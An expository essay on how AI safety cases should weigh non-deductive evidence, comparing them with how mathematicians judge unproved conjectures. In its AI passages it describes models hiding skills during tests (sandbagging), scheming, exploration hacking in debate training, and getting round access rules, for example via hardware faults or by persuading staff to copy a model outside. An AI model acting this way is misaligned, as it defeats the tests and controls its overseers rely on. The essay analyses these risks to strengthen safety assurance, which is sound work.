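# How safety cases should weigh non-deductive evidence when proofs are unavailable

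## What a safety case is and what counts as non-deductive evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and other hazardous systems, and since 2024 AI developers and government institutes have begun to draft them for the most capable AI models. Some claims in a safety case can be proved mathematically, but the most important ones usually cannot. For example, nobody can currently prove that a large AI model lacks a dangerous skill, or that it will behave in use as it did in tests. For such claims, the case's writers and readers must rely on non-deductive evidence, which makes a claim more credible without guaranteeing it.

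Mathematicians often hold confident beliefs about statements that nobody has proved. Franklin (2020) notes in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* that they speak of such conjectures as confirmed by evidence that falls short of proof. Their experience is some guide to how much weight such evidence deserves and how it misleads.

### Definition and parts

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard Def Stan 00-056 defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. Many later authors borrow this wording. The ministry's guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), allows the evidence to be factual, historical, analytical, judgmental or drawn from tests, without giving proof special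 status. Because a safety case applies to a particular use and environment, a case for a coding agent inside one company, under that company's monitoring, gives no assurance to another company that buys the same agent and monitors it differently.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965, and follows its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to advanced AI. In this version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%.

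Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases leave out much of what safety cases involve in other industries. An aircraft maker builds its case from the first design decisions onward, so a successful test flight confirms what the engineers already had reason to expect. AI developers tend to assemble theirs after training, and argue mainly that they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. The objection concerns evidence as well as procedure, because a developer who knows little about why a system works has to rely mostly on test results.

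A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system or its surroundings. The whole case exists to support the top claim. Lower claims support the top claim, and leaf claims, at the bottom, rest directly on evidence such as measurements, experiments or reviews. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out a method that several AI researchers have since adopted. In this method, each step has a side-claim that states why the lower claims are together enough to support the one above. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

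### An example: an AI coding agent

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, wrote a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. A much reduced version has two lower claims and four leaves:

```
TOP CLAIM  Over three months, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000
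           chance of causing unacceptable harm.
│
├── CLAIM 1  The chance of harm through code that the agent writes
│   │        is below 1 in 20,000.
│   ├── LEAF A  The merging software rejects every change that has
│   │           no approved ticket.                      [provable]
│   └── LEAF B  Reviewers and checking tools catch nearly all
│               harmful changes that do have a ticket.
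│                                                    [not provable]
│
└── CLAIM 2  The chance of harm through the agent's actions on the
    │        company's own systems is below 1 in 20,000.
    ├── LEAF C  The access rules give the agent no permission to
    │           alter those systems.                     [provable]
    └── LEAF D  The agent lacks the skill to get round the access
                rules unnoticed.                     [not provable]
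```

Unacceptable harm, in the RobotCorp case, means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

Leaves A and C concern ordinary software with exact rules. Engineers can write these rules in formal notation and prove that a program obeys them, although the proof does not show that the rules are the right ones. Leaf B depends on the attention of human reviewers and on harmful changes that nobody has thought of yet. Evidence for it would come from planting harmful changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. Leaf D concerns the abilities of a trained neural network, and "skill at getting round rules unnoticed" has no formal description that a proof could use. Testers would instead set the agent tasks that call for stealth and record its failures.

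Such a result does not by itself establish the leaf claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about what someone measured (the agent failed these stealth tasks) from the claim that the safety case needs (the agent lacks the skill). They illustrate the difference with American aircraft returning from combat in the Second World War, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that extra armour belonged on the engines, although the fuselage seemed to need it more, because the figures covered only aircraft that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

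*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater, and Leaf D could face all of them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a logged occasion on which the agent got past the rules. An undermining defeater concerns the quality of the evidence; for example, the scoring may have been unreliable. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. If the agent recognised the tasks as a test and held back, its poor score is accurate but doesn't show what it can do. The paper's list of defeaters for RobotCorp marks this possibility as open, and as highly severe for the part of the case that relies on the agent's inability.

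The full RobotCorp case assigns half of the 1 in 10,000 risk to harm involving human malice. The rest is split between honest mistakes by the agent and scheming (covertly pursuing an aim the company does not share), at 1 in 40,000 each. These figures come from dividing a target, not from measurement. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the target, and they have yet to gather the evidence for the controls.

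### Deductive and non-deductive support

A deductive argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Non-deductive evidence, which engineers often call inductive, makes a conclusion more credible but does not guarantee it. The distinction does not depend on notation, so a safety case written in ordinary prose can be deductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* gives an example of a deductive argument in plain English: every even number above 2 is composite (a product of smaller numbers), 1058 is an even number above 2, and so 1058 is composite.

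Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, shows how a proof differs from non-deductive evidence. One kind of non-deductive evidence is checked cases. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) reports that computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Another is analogy with a similar statement that mathematicians have already proved, such as that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. A third is a heuristic argument, which would treat the primes as if they were scattered at random and estimate how many ways a large even number can be written as a sum of two primes. Only a proof, a chain of deductive steps from accepted axioms, would cover every even number.

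Bloomfield and Rushby want every step from claim to claim in a safety case to be deductive. They argue that if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the claim above them, the step is either a fallacy or missing a claim. Non-deductive support then enters where evidence supports the leaf claims, the lowest in the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues would accept it there once it crosses a credibility threshold that the assessors set in advance.

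This discipline makes doubt easier to find without reducing it. In the RobotCorp tree, claims 1 and 2 establish the top claim only if the agent has no third route to harm, and nobody can deduce that side-claim. The step to the top claim looked complete until Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British guidance on the risk from human insiders and noticed that they had not considered the agent's possible influence over employees.

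### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its most convenient form for this purpose is

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The old odds express the prior, the degree of belief before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a claim C and evidence E:

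P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The formula follows from the more familiar version of the rule, P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E). Dividing this equation for C by the same equation for not C cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is often the hardest quantity to estimate.

Suppose someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining. A colleague walks in with a wet umbrella. If 60% of people who arrive during rain carry a wet umbrella, and 5% of those who arrive in dry weather do (perhaps after an earlier shower), the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by 12 gives 3:1, or a 75% chance of rain. A dry umbrella in an office where everyone carries one every day would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and would barely change the odds.

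Bloomfield and Rushby include the logarithm of the likelihood ratio among their measures of the weight of evidence, and credit it to the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. A high final probability for a leaf claim can come from strong evidence or from a prior belief in the claim, and a measure like this separates the two.

Two of the researchers behind the RobotCorp case had earlier applied this reasoning to a real safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. They judged DeepMind's test results to be moderate support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but weak support for the claim the safety case needs,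 which is that the model lacks such stealth in deployment. They left numerical estimates out of their main text because, they said, the numbers would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Those seem fair reasons to distrust a calculated total. The comparison behind the ratio is still worth making in words, because a reviewer then has to ask how likely the same test results would have been if the claim were false.

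### Why mathematics is a useful comparison, and where it fails

Open questions in mathematics have exact answers, and a proof or counterexample shows whether people who held a belief on partial evidence were right. The statement about odd numbers and three primes, for instance, is now a theorem. But DeDeo recalls a pattern in the count of primes that holds for small numbers and that J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 must eventually fail. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, follows George Pólya in arguing that mathematicians revise their beliefs about unproved statements in a broadly Bayesian way. If he is right, mathematics has both graded beliefs and eventual answers to compare them with, a combination that AI safety mostly lacks.

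The most serious weakness of the comparison is that an AI model, unlike a number, may react to being tested. It may be able to detect that it is under test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and then behave differently. Suppose a model without some dangerous skill always fails a test for it, while a model with the skill deliberately fails nine times in ten. A failed test then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so it barely raises the odds that the model is harmless.

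A wrong belief about numbers also rarely does harm. Cryptography is an exception, since working systems depend on unproved statements about how hard certain computations are. For most conjectures, evidence short of proof serves to justify further work, as Franklin observes, and a mathematician who backs a false one loses some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traditional view that such evidence helps mathematicians discover results but only proof can justify them. A company deciding whether to release a model can't reserve justification for proof. It must act on the evidence it has, and waiting has drawbacks too.

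Safety claims are often vaguer than conjectures, and evidence cannot settle a claim whose terms are still open to argument. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found no definition of "severe harm" in it and had to adopt their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Unlike a theorem about primes, which stays true, a safety claim can become false when the system changes, so RobotCorp would have to validate its agent again whenever the model, the software around it or the agent's permissions changed.

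Experience also corrects mistaken safety claims slowly. No single observation can refute a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 the way one counterexample would refute Goldbach's conjecture. The probability of three months without an accident is 99.99% if the risk over that period is 1 in 10,000 and 99% if it is 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so three months without an accident hardly helps to distinguish a system that meets its target from one that is a hundred times more dangerous.

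## What a proof about an AI system would leave unproved

To prove that an AI system is safe, someone first has to write down in mathematical terms which outcomes count as harm. They also need a model of the world, which gives the outcomes that can follow from each thing the system does. The proof is then a derivation showing that the system, acting in the modelled world, produces harm with at most a stated probability. If H is the set of harmful outcomes, M the world model and S the system, the theorem has the form

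**P(H, when S acts in M) ≤ δ**

where δ is the tolerated risk, such as the 1 in 10,000 of the RobotCorp case.

Suppose RobotCorp wanted to prove that a control program written by its agent will never injure a worker. No programming language has a term for injury, so engineers might define a harmful event, H, as any moment when a robot arm moves faster than 25 centimetres a second within a metre of a person. Their model, M, would describe the arm's motors, the sensors that detect people and how far a worker can move between two sensor readings. The engineers might well derive from H and M that the program always slows the arm in time. The theorem would not cover a heavy part slipping out of a stationary gripper, which H omits, or a sensor covered in dust, which M omits.

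### The proposal for guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems around theorems of this form. They call the definition of acceptable outcomes the safety specification, and they add a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that other people can audit. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

The best argument for the proposal is that tests sample a limited number of situations, whereas a proof covers every situation that the world model allows. This matters most with a system that can recognise a test, because it could hide a skill during testing, but the proof would hold whatever the system did. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, so a developer could let an untrusted AI search for one and rely only on a small checking program. The proof does not have to be about the large neural network itself.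 The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, in which a "gatekeeper" would check a more capable AI's proposed actions before they take effect.

In 2024 it was an open question whether anyone could produce proofs on the necessary scale. A later result in mathematics is somewhat encouraging. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of the primes, which he had found with a great deal of help from the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) quotes a joint statement from the organisation that develops Lean and the one that maintains its main library, Mathlib, which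 said a day after the release that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

### Objections and replies

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues against such guarantees. He mainly objects that a proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model connecting those symbols to the world. He doubts that anyone can build a good enough model for the harms people fear most, because that would mean modeling human biology for an engineered pathogen, or the beliefs of the people it talks to for a persuasive AI. Even an accurate model would need measurements of the particular machine in use, which could wear out or be tampered with after inspection. Dickson also doubts that progress in AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

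Supporters of the programme already define a guarantee as relative to a world model, so they concede the basic point. They can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it overestimates the danger. To show that a robot arm stops in time, engineers can assume that a worker may walk in any direction at up to two metres a second, without predicting where the worker will go. Designers can also limit what the system can affect, so they have less of the world to model.

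Cryptography offers a precedent for relying on assumptions that nobody can prove. The security proofs of many encryption methods assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers treat this hardness assumption as an axiom. Because many methods share it, many people have a reason to attack it, which makes them more likely to find any flaw. But if the assumption is false, everything built on it would fail.

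An attacker can also violate a proof's assumptions about hardware. Programmers usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and a proof that relied on the assumption no longer applies. A capable AI system trying to get around its restrictions would have reason to search for such gaps.

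Dickson's doubt about progress in AI now looks mistaken when it comes to finding proofs. His doubt about models has held up better, because being able to prove theorems about primes does not give anyone a model of an epidemic or an office full of people. The replies work best for narrow parts of a system, such as the access rules in RobotCorp's Leaf C, and do little to support a claim about the agent's skills, such as Leaf D.

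### A theorem inside a safety case

A theorem can also support a safety case without covering the whole of it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch such a case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results, and that its supervisors can't reliably catch it because it is slightly better than people at the work. Theirs was the first safety case sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

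The training method is debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges some part of the argument, and training rewards the systems according to the verdict. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a "prover" called Alice breaks an answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator" called Bob assigns a probability to each. The hope is that honesty earns the highest reward. The case then rests on four claims:

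1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which both debaters play their best strategies most of the time.
2. In any such approximate equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the system is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a limit ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

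Only the second claim resembles a theorem. It concerns what follows if the debaters play well, and mathematicians can study the rules of the game without examining any particular neural network. Earlier work had shown that debaters with unlimited computing power can lead a judge with modest resources to the right answer on a very large class of problems, including some whose solutions would take exponentially long even to check. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side is able to find. Under older rules, this could force a draw. Buhl and colleagues believe that the rules for Alice and Bob make it a losing strategy.

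Even if that is right, the theorem doesn't show that a trained system has reached an equilibrium. The main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. For instance, Alice might never use a strong counterargument that she doesn't want people to know about. Her training scores would level off, much as they would at a real equilibrium. The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain one.

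They offer ideas that would all yield non-deductive evidence. Developers could hold Alice fixed and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward hardly fell, the attempt to refute the claim would have failed. Developers could also study model organisms, which are models trained to have a harmful trait, and see which training methods force them to explore. That would support an argument by analogy from these models to the real system. Finally, developers could look inside the network and use a heuristic argument to estimate whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because of poor exploration.

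The other premises need different evidence. The table below lists each one, the evidence that could support it and how that evidence could mislead.

| Premise | What it asserts | Evidence that could support it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The model has not held back from strategies that would earn it more reward. | Failed attempts to beat it with further training; analogy with model organisms; heuristic arguments about the network | The model may hold back in the new training too, or differ from the model organisms. |
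| Stability | Small changes in the probabilities given to the smaller claims do not change the answer. | Checked cases, in which researchers vary the probabilities on sample questions | The sample may contain easier questions than real research does. |
| Good human input | Human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. | Experiments on questions whose answers the researchers know | People may make different mistakes on questions that nobody can check. |
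| Low stakes | A few bad decisions can do only a little damage. | Proofs about the software that confines the agent; failed break-in attempts; judgement about its influence on staff | Nobody may have thought of the route by which harm occurs. |

Stability differs from the rest because its failure doesn't directly make the system dangerous. Where it fails, the protocol returns no answer. This makes the system less useful, and possibly too limited to be worth running, but doesn't cause false answers.

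Experiments on debate give mixed support to the premise about human input. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. So far it has not done so in experiments where the difference in information was small or absent. If an AI researcher outperforms its supervisors, its advantage may lie more in reasoning than in access to facts, so the favourable results may come from the less relevant kind of experiment.

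The low-stakes premise is that ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause compared with the best one, and k is the delay before the system is retrained. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is then at most some constant times ρk√T. If T grows 100-fold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, this limit grows only 10-fold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But if a single answer could persuade an employee to copy the model to an outside server, ρ would be so large that the formula, though still correct, would not rule out any of the outcomes people fear.

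The fraction in the second claim has a similar limitation. An agent that answers 20,000 questions a year with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 20 wrong answers, and nobody can tell from the theorem which ones they are. A research team could probably cope with 20 random errors, but 20 false answers about the safety of the company's next model could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues try to limit the damage by restricting the agent's environment. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A separate copy that talks to staff cannot run code, though it can still try to persuade them.

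Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch. They hope better exploration guarantees would change this, and they suggest combining the argument with evidence from behavioural tests and the model's internals.

### Whether the formal statement says what its authors meant

Even when no premise is in doubt, the formal statement that a proof establishes may differ from what people take it to mean. A 2026 dispute over a mathematical conjecture shows how doubts about this can arise even for a proof that a computer has checked in full.

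Connes's rigidity conjecture concerns groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. From any group, mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra, which may lose some information about the group. For example, one can add the numbers 0 to 3 like hours on a four-hour clock, so that 1 + 1 = 2, or write them in binary and add each digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. These two rules give different groups with the same von Neumann algebra.

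Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that no such loss occurs for groups with two properties. The first, called ICC, means that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are its counterparts elsewhere in the group. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is a form of rigidity. Roughly, if the group almost fixes some direction in a space, it must fix some direction exactly. A counterexample must therefore be two different groups that each have both properties and share the same algebra.

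On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results found by an internal model, including a disproof of this conjecture. The disproof builds an infinite family of groups from the difference between adding with and without carrying. The model also wrote the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the published files list no use of "sorry", Lean's word for a missing proof, in the main result of any of the ten.

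In September theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, drew attention to a paper that called the disproof invalid. According to its abstract, the critic traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, found "two independent paths to failure", and formalised both obstructions in Lean, also without using "sorry". The abstract also says that the conjecture "remains open".

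Both sides thus had Lean code that reportedly passed the checker. If neither had added an axiom of its own, and Lean is consistent, both checked statements are true and cannot contradict each other. The dispute must then be about what the statements mean. Either OpenAI's formal statement was not about the groups in Connes's conjecture, or the critic's theorems were not about OpenAI's construction. For example, a definition of property (T) with a condition missing might admit groups that lack the property, and Lean would accept a correct proof about them. Running the checker again would not reveal such a mistake, so someone has to read the definitions and compare them with the ones mathematicians use.

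Other mathematical work showed that the conjecture is false, so the critic was wrong to say that it remained open. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructs a different pair of groups and proves that they have all the required properties. Zhou worked independently of OpenAI, though with help from one of its public models, and had a preliminary proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, gives a further counterexample with another pair.

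This doesn't confirm all of OpenAI's result, because Zhou provides one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's theorem asserts an infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki note that nobody had independently reproduced the stronger statement. They found one expert assessment of the disproof, which was favourable. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T), which supports the view that the construction addresses the right conjecture. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the online reference work MathWorld, lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI's groups. That is weaker evidence, since such an entry doesn't show how closely anyone checked the proof. Together, this non-deductive evidence makes it likely that OpenAI's theorem means what the company said.

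Sienicki and Sienicki separate three things that readers tend to confuse: the statement encoded in Lean, the theorem in the published paper and the achievement that the announcement describes. Anyone, including a critic, can make an error when moving from one to another. In one case, reviewers objected to a different OpenAI result because a formula seemed to contain the probability of success where the argument needed the probability of failure. The original formula had a bar over one symbol to indicate failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped it. The reviewers withdrew the objection.

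The gap between formal and intended statements soon appeared on a larger scale. In October OpenAI released 722 papers and said that it had formally verified about 42% of them. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported that a handful of the Lean statements had technical problems, which were easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, said that no automatic method can establish that a Lean statement matches the mathematics, so human experts have to read it. Some of the formalisations appeared to him to prove less than the papers claimed, but he had not confirmed this.

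Some statements are much easier to read than others. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once the function it concerns is defined, and mathematicians have worked with that function for more than 150 years. They could inspect those lines without reading the other 17 million. A definition of "severe harm" by an AI system would have no such history. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to supply their own definition, and a formal version would also have to specify which deaths and losses count as caused by the system.

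A checked proof removes nearly all doubt about the derivation in a safety argument, but it takes non-deductive evidence to judge whether the premises are true and whether the specification excludes the harm that people care about. Someone who is 70% sure that a debate-trained model explored properly can't get more than 70% confidence from a theorem that assumes it did. A proof can still be worth having if these questions are easier to investigate than the original one. One reason Buhl and colleagues give for working on exploration guarantees is that whether a model has passed up reward in training is a fairly well-defined question, which researchers can study without first agreeing on a definition of scheming.

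## How partial evidence changes belief in a mathematical statement

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya described how mathematicians judge statements they cannot yet prove. He set out short patterns of inference that end in "more credible" instead of "true". Pólya gave persuasive examples but did not explain why the patterns work. Gowers explains them with Bayes' rule.

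### Pólya's patterns

If an unproved statement A implies a consequence B that can be checked, finding that B is true makes A more credible. It does not prove A, because B might be true for some other reason. According to Pólya, confirming B makes A very much more credible if B is "very improbable in itself", but only a little more credible if B is "quite probable in itself".

Bayes' rule gives both results. Since A implies B, the probability of B given A is 1, and the rule becomes

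**P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A))**

Suppose a mathematician gives A a 50% chance of being true, then confirms B, which A implies. If B had only a 5% chance of holding if A were false, confirming it raises the probability of A to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 95%. If B had a 90% chance of holding if A were false, the probability of A rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 53%. Each denominator adds the probability that A is true to the probability that A is false and B holds anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1 / P(B | not A), which is 20 for the surprising consequence and about 1.1 for the unsurprising one.

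The table shows the belief in A after somebody has verified B, for three starting points.

| Belief in A beforehand | If B had a 90% chance without A | If B had a 50% chance without A | If B had a 5% chance without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 17% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 95% |

A far-fetched conjecture remains improbable even when a surprising consequence of it turns out to be true, as the top row shows. Gowers calls this reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because mathematicians mostly use phrases such as "almost certainly" instead of numbers. He was still willing to give the Riemann hypothesis, unproved when he wrote, at least a 90% chance.

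Franklin's *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics* describes an example from the 1970s, when mathematicians were trying to list all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite group. They suspected that an enormous one existed, which they called the Monster, but nobody had constructed it. They worked out that it would have to contain two smaller simple groups that nobody had suspected, and then proved that both exist. Michael Aschbacher, a leader of the project, took this as "very good evidence" for the Monster, because a theory had made a new prediction that came true. Robert Griess later showed that the Monster exists.

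Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, adds that a conjecture gains more support from consequences that are numerous, varied and independent of one another, and from those discovered after the conjecture was made and without relying on it. An eighteenth-century example shows why the last condition matters. Leonhard Euler concluded, by steps he could not justify, that the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, and he found that the two agreed to seven decimal places. A wrong formula would match that closely by luck perhaps once in ten million tries. But someone who tested ten million formulas against the sum should expect about one false match, so the agreement is strong evidence only if Euler did not find his formula by such a search. As a further check, a similar method gave him the correct value of another infinite sum, which mathematicians had already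 proved. He later proved the π²/6 result.

### Why a broader or more exact claim can gain more

Suppose someone finds two primes that add up to 10,000,000. Goldbach's conjecture implies that such a pair exists, but anyone who knows how plentiful the primes are would have expected one even if the conjecture failed for some other number, so finding it is almost no evidence for the conjecture. The heuristic principle that the primes behave like randomly chosen numbers also gives an estimate of how many such pairs there are. The count could have been very different from the estimate, so a close match is much stronger evidence for the principle than a single pair is for the conjecture. The principle can also be tested on its predictions about other questions, such as how often two primes differ by 2.

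Gowers argues that evidence for a general statement G may raise the probability of a conjecture A that G implies, such as Goldbach's. Because G implies A, G can never be more probable than A. If evidence raises G's probability above A's earlier probability, A's probability must rise too. For example, suppose A starts at 50% and G at 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of G changes G's odds from 1:4 to 25:1, a probability of about 96%. A must then be at least that probable, although nobody has tested it directly.

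*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician's beliefs as a network in which a proved consequence raises confidence in its premises and a disproved one lowers it. A failed prediction could therefore weaken many beliefs that depend on the same principle. Gowers mentions one or two subtle exceptions to the principle about primes, which specialists understand well enough to adjust for. Adjusting for them seems reasonable, but agreement with the cases that prompted the adjustment should not count as evidence for the adjusted principle.

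Safety cases could make more use of exact predictions. In the RobotCorp example, Leaf D is the claim that the coding agent lacks the skill to get round its access rules unnoticed. The obvious prediction is that the agent will fail tests of stealth, but an agent hiding its skill could fulfil that prediction by failing every test. The engineers could instead predict that the agent will succeed on tasks of up to four steps and fail on longer ones, in six unrelated kinds of task. An agent hiding its skill would be less likely to produce this pattern, so observing the pattern would be stronger evidence for Leaf D. It would still not be conclusive, since an agent that knew what the engineers expected might produce the pattern deliberately.

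### What the probability of a fixed truth could mean

A mathematical statement is already true or false, so it is odd to call one 70% likely. Gowers compares it to a coin that has landed but is still under someone's hand. An observer can give heads a 50% chance because coins land heads half the time. Some mathematical statements can be treated the same way. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to 1,000,000, and asked whether the result, 1,006,441, was prime. About 7% of numbers in that range are prime, so 7% was a reasonable answer until he looked the number up and found that it was prime. Goldbach's conjecture is harder to treat this way because it does not obviously belong to a large class of similar statements.

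Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2", as every mathematical truth does. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so someone who followed the rules of probability perfectly would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

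The puzzle also applies to AI models. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed, from uncertainty about what a known computation will produce. A developer who has all the numbers that make up a neural network could in principle work out its response to any given input, but there are far too many inputs to try them all. Much of the doubt about what a model would do therefore resembles doubt about a distant digit of π.

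Franklin regards probability as a measure of how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. He thinks this support is a logical relation weaker than implication, so two reviewers who disagree about the same evidence cannot both be right, even if neither can put a number on it. He explains how evidence can support a mathematical statement without a known proof by observing that two statements can be logically connected in more than one way. Before the Greeks developed geometry, people could measure many triangles with equal sides, find equal angles every time, and conclude that the next such triangle would have equal angles too. The later proof added a deductive connection without cancelling the support from the measurements. This is a good defence of the earlier reasoning, but it is hard to fit into standard probability theory, where the probability of a conclusion given some evidence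 has a single value. That value must be 1 if the evidence implies the conclusion, whether or not anyone knows that it does. Franklin does not say how to calculate with the weaker kind of support.

Gowers suggests that judgements about unproved statements are about whether certain reasons exist. His no-miracle principle holds that an apparent miracle in mathematics always has a reason. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be such a miracle, because a large even number normally has a great many chances to be a sum of two primes. It would therefore need a reason, and mathematicians have found no hint of one in centuries of work on the primes. On this account, the probability is a frequency, the share of comparable miracles that turn out to have an explanation.

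A judgement about how likely a mathematical statement is to be true can be sensible and still wrong. The number e^(π√163) looks like an arbitrary combination of well-known constants, so the chance that it lies within a trillionth of a whole number seems negligible. Yet its value is about 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. It is this close to a whole number because of a special property of 163, and someone who knew of that property would have given different odds.

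Gowers restricts the principle to natural statements, which people can describe simply and without arbitrary constants, because otherwise countless ordinary facts would count as miracles. The six digits of π that begin at the 20th decimal place are 626433, which was exactly as unlikely as 000000, but only 000000 would have been startling. The boundary is a matter of judgement. Six 9s in a row occur within the first 800 digits of π, and Gowers finds this surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. He says he cannot justify the principle and finds it mysterious that mathematics should work this way. Even so, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites it as an important motivation for seeking formal rules for estimating quantities without proof.

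Garrabrant and colleagues take a different approach and drop the demand that beliefs be consistent at every moment. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a 70% belief. Each day a slow theorem-proving process adds to the list of proved statements, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. The market meets the logical induction criterion if

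**no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.**

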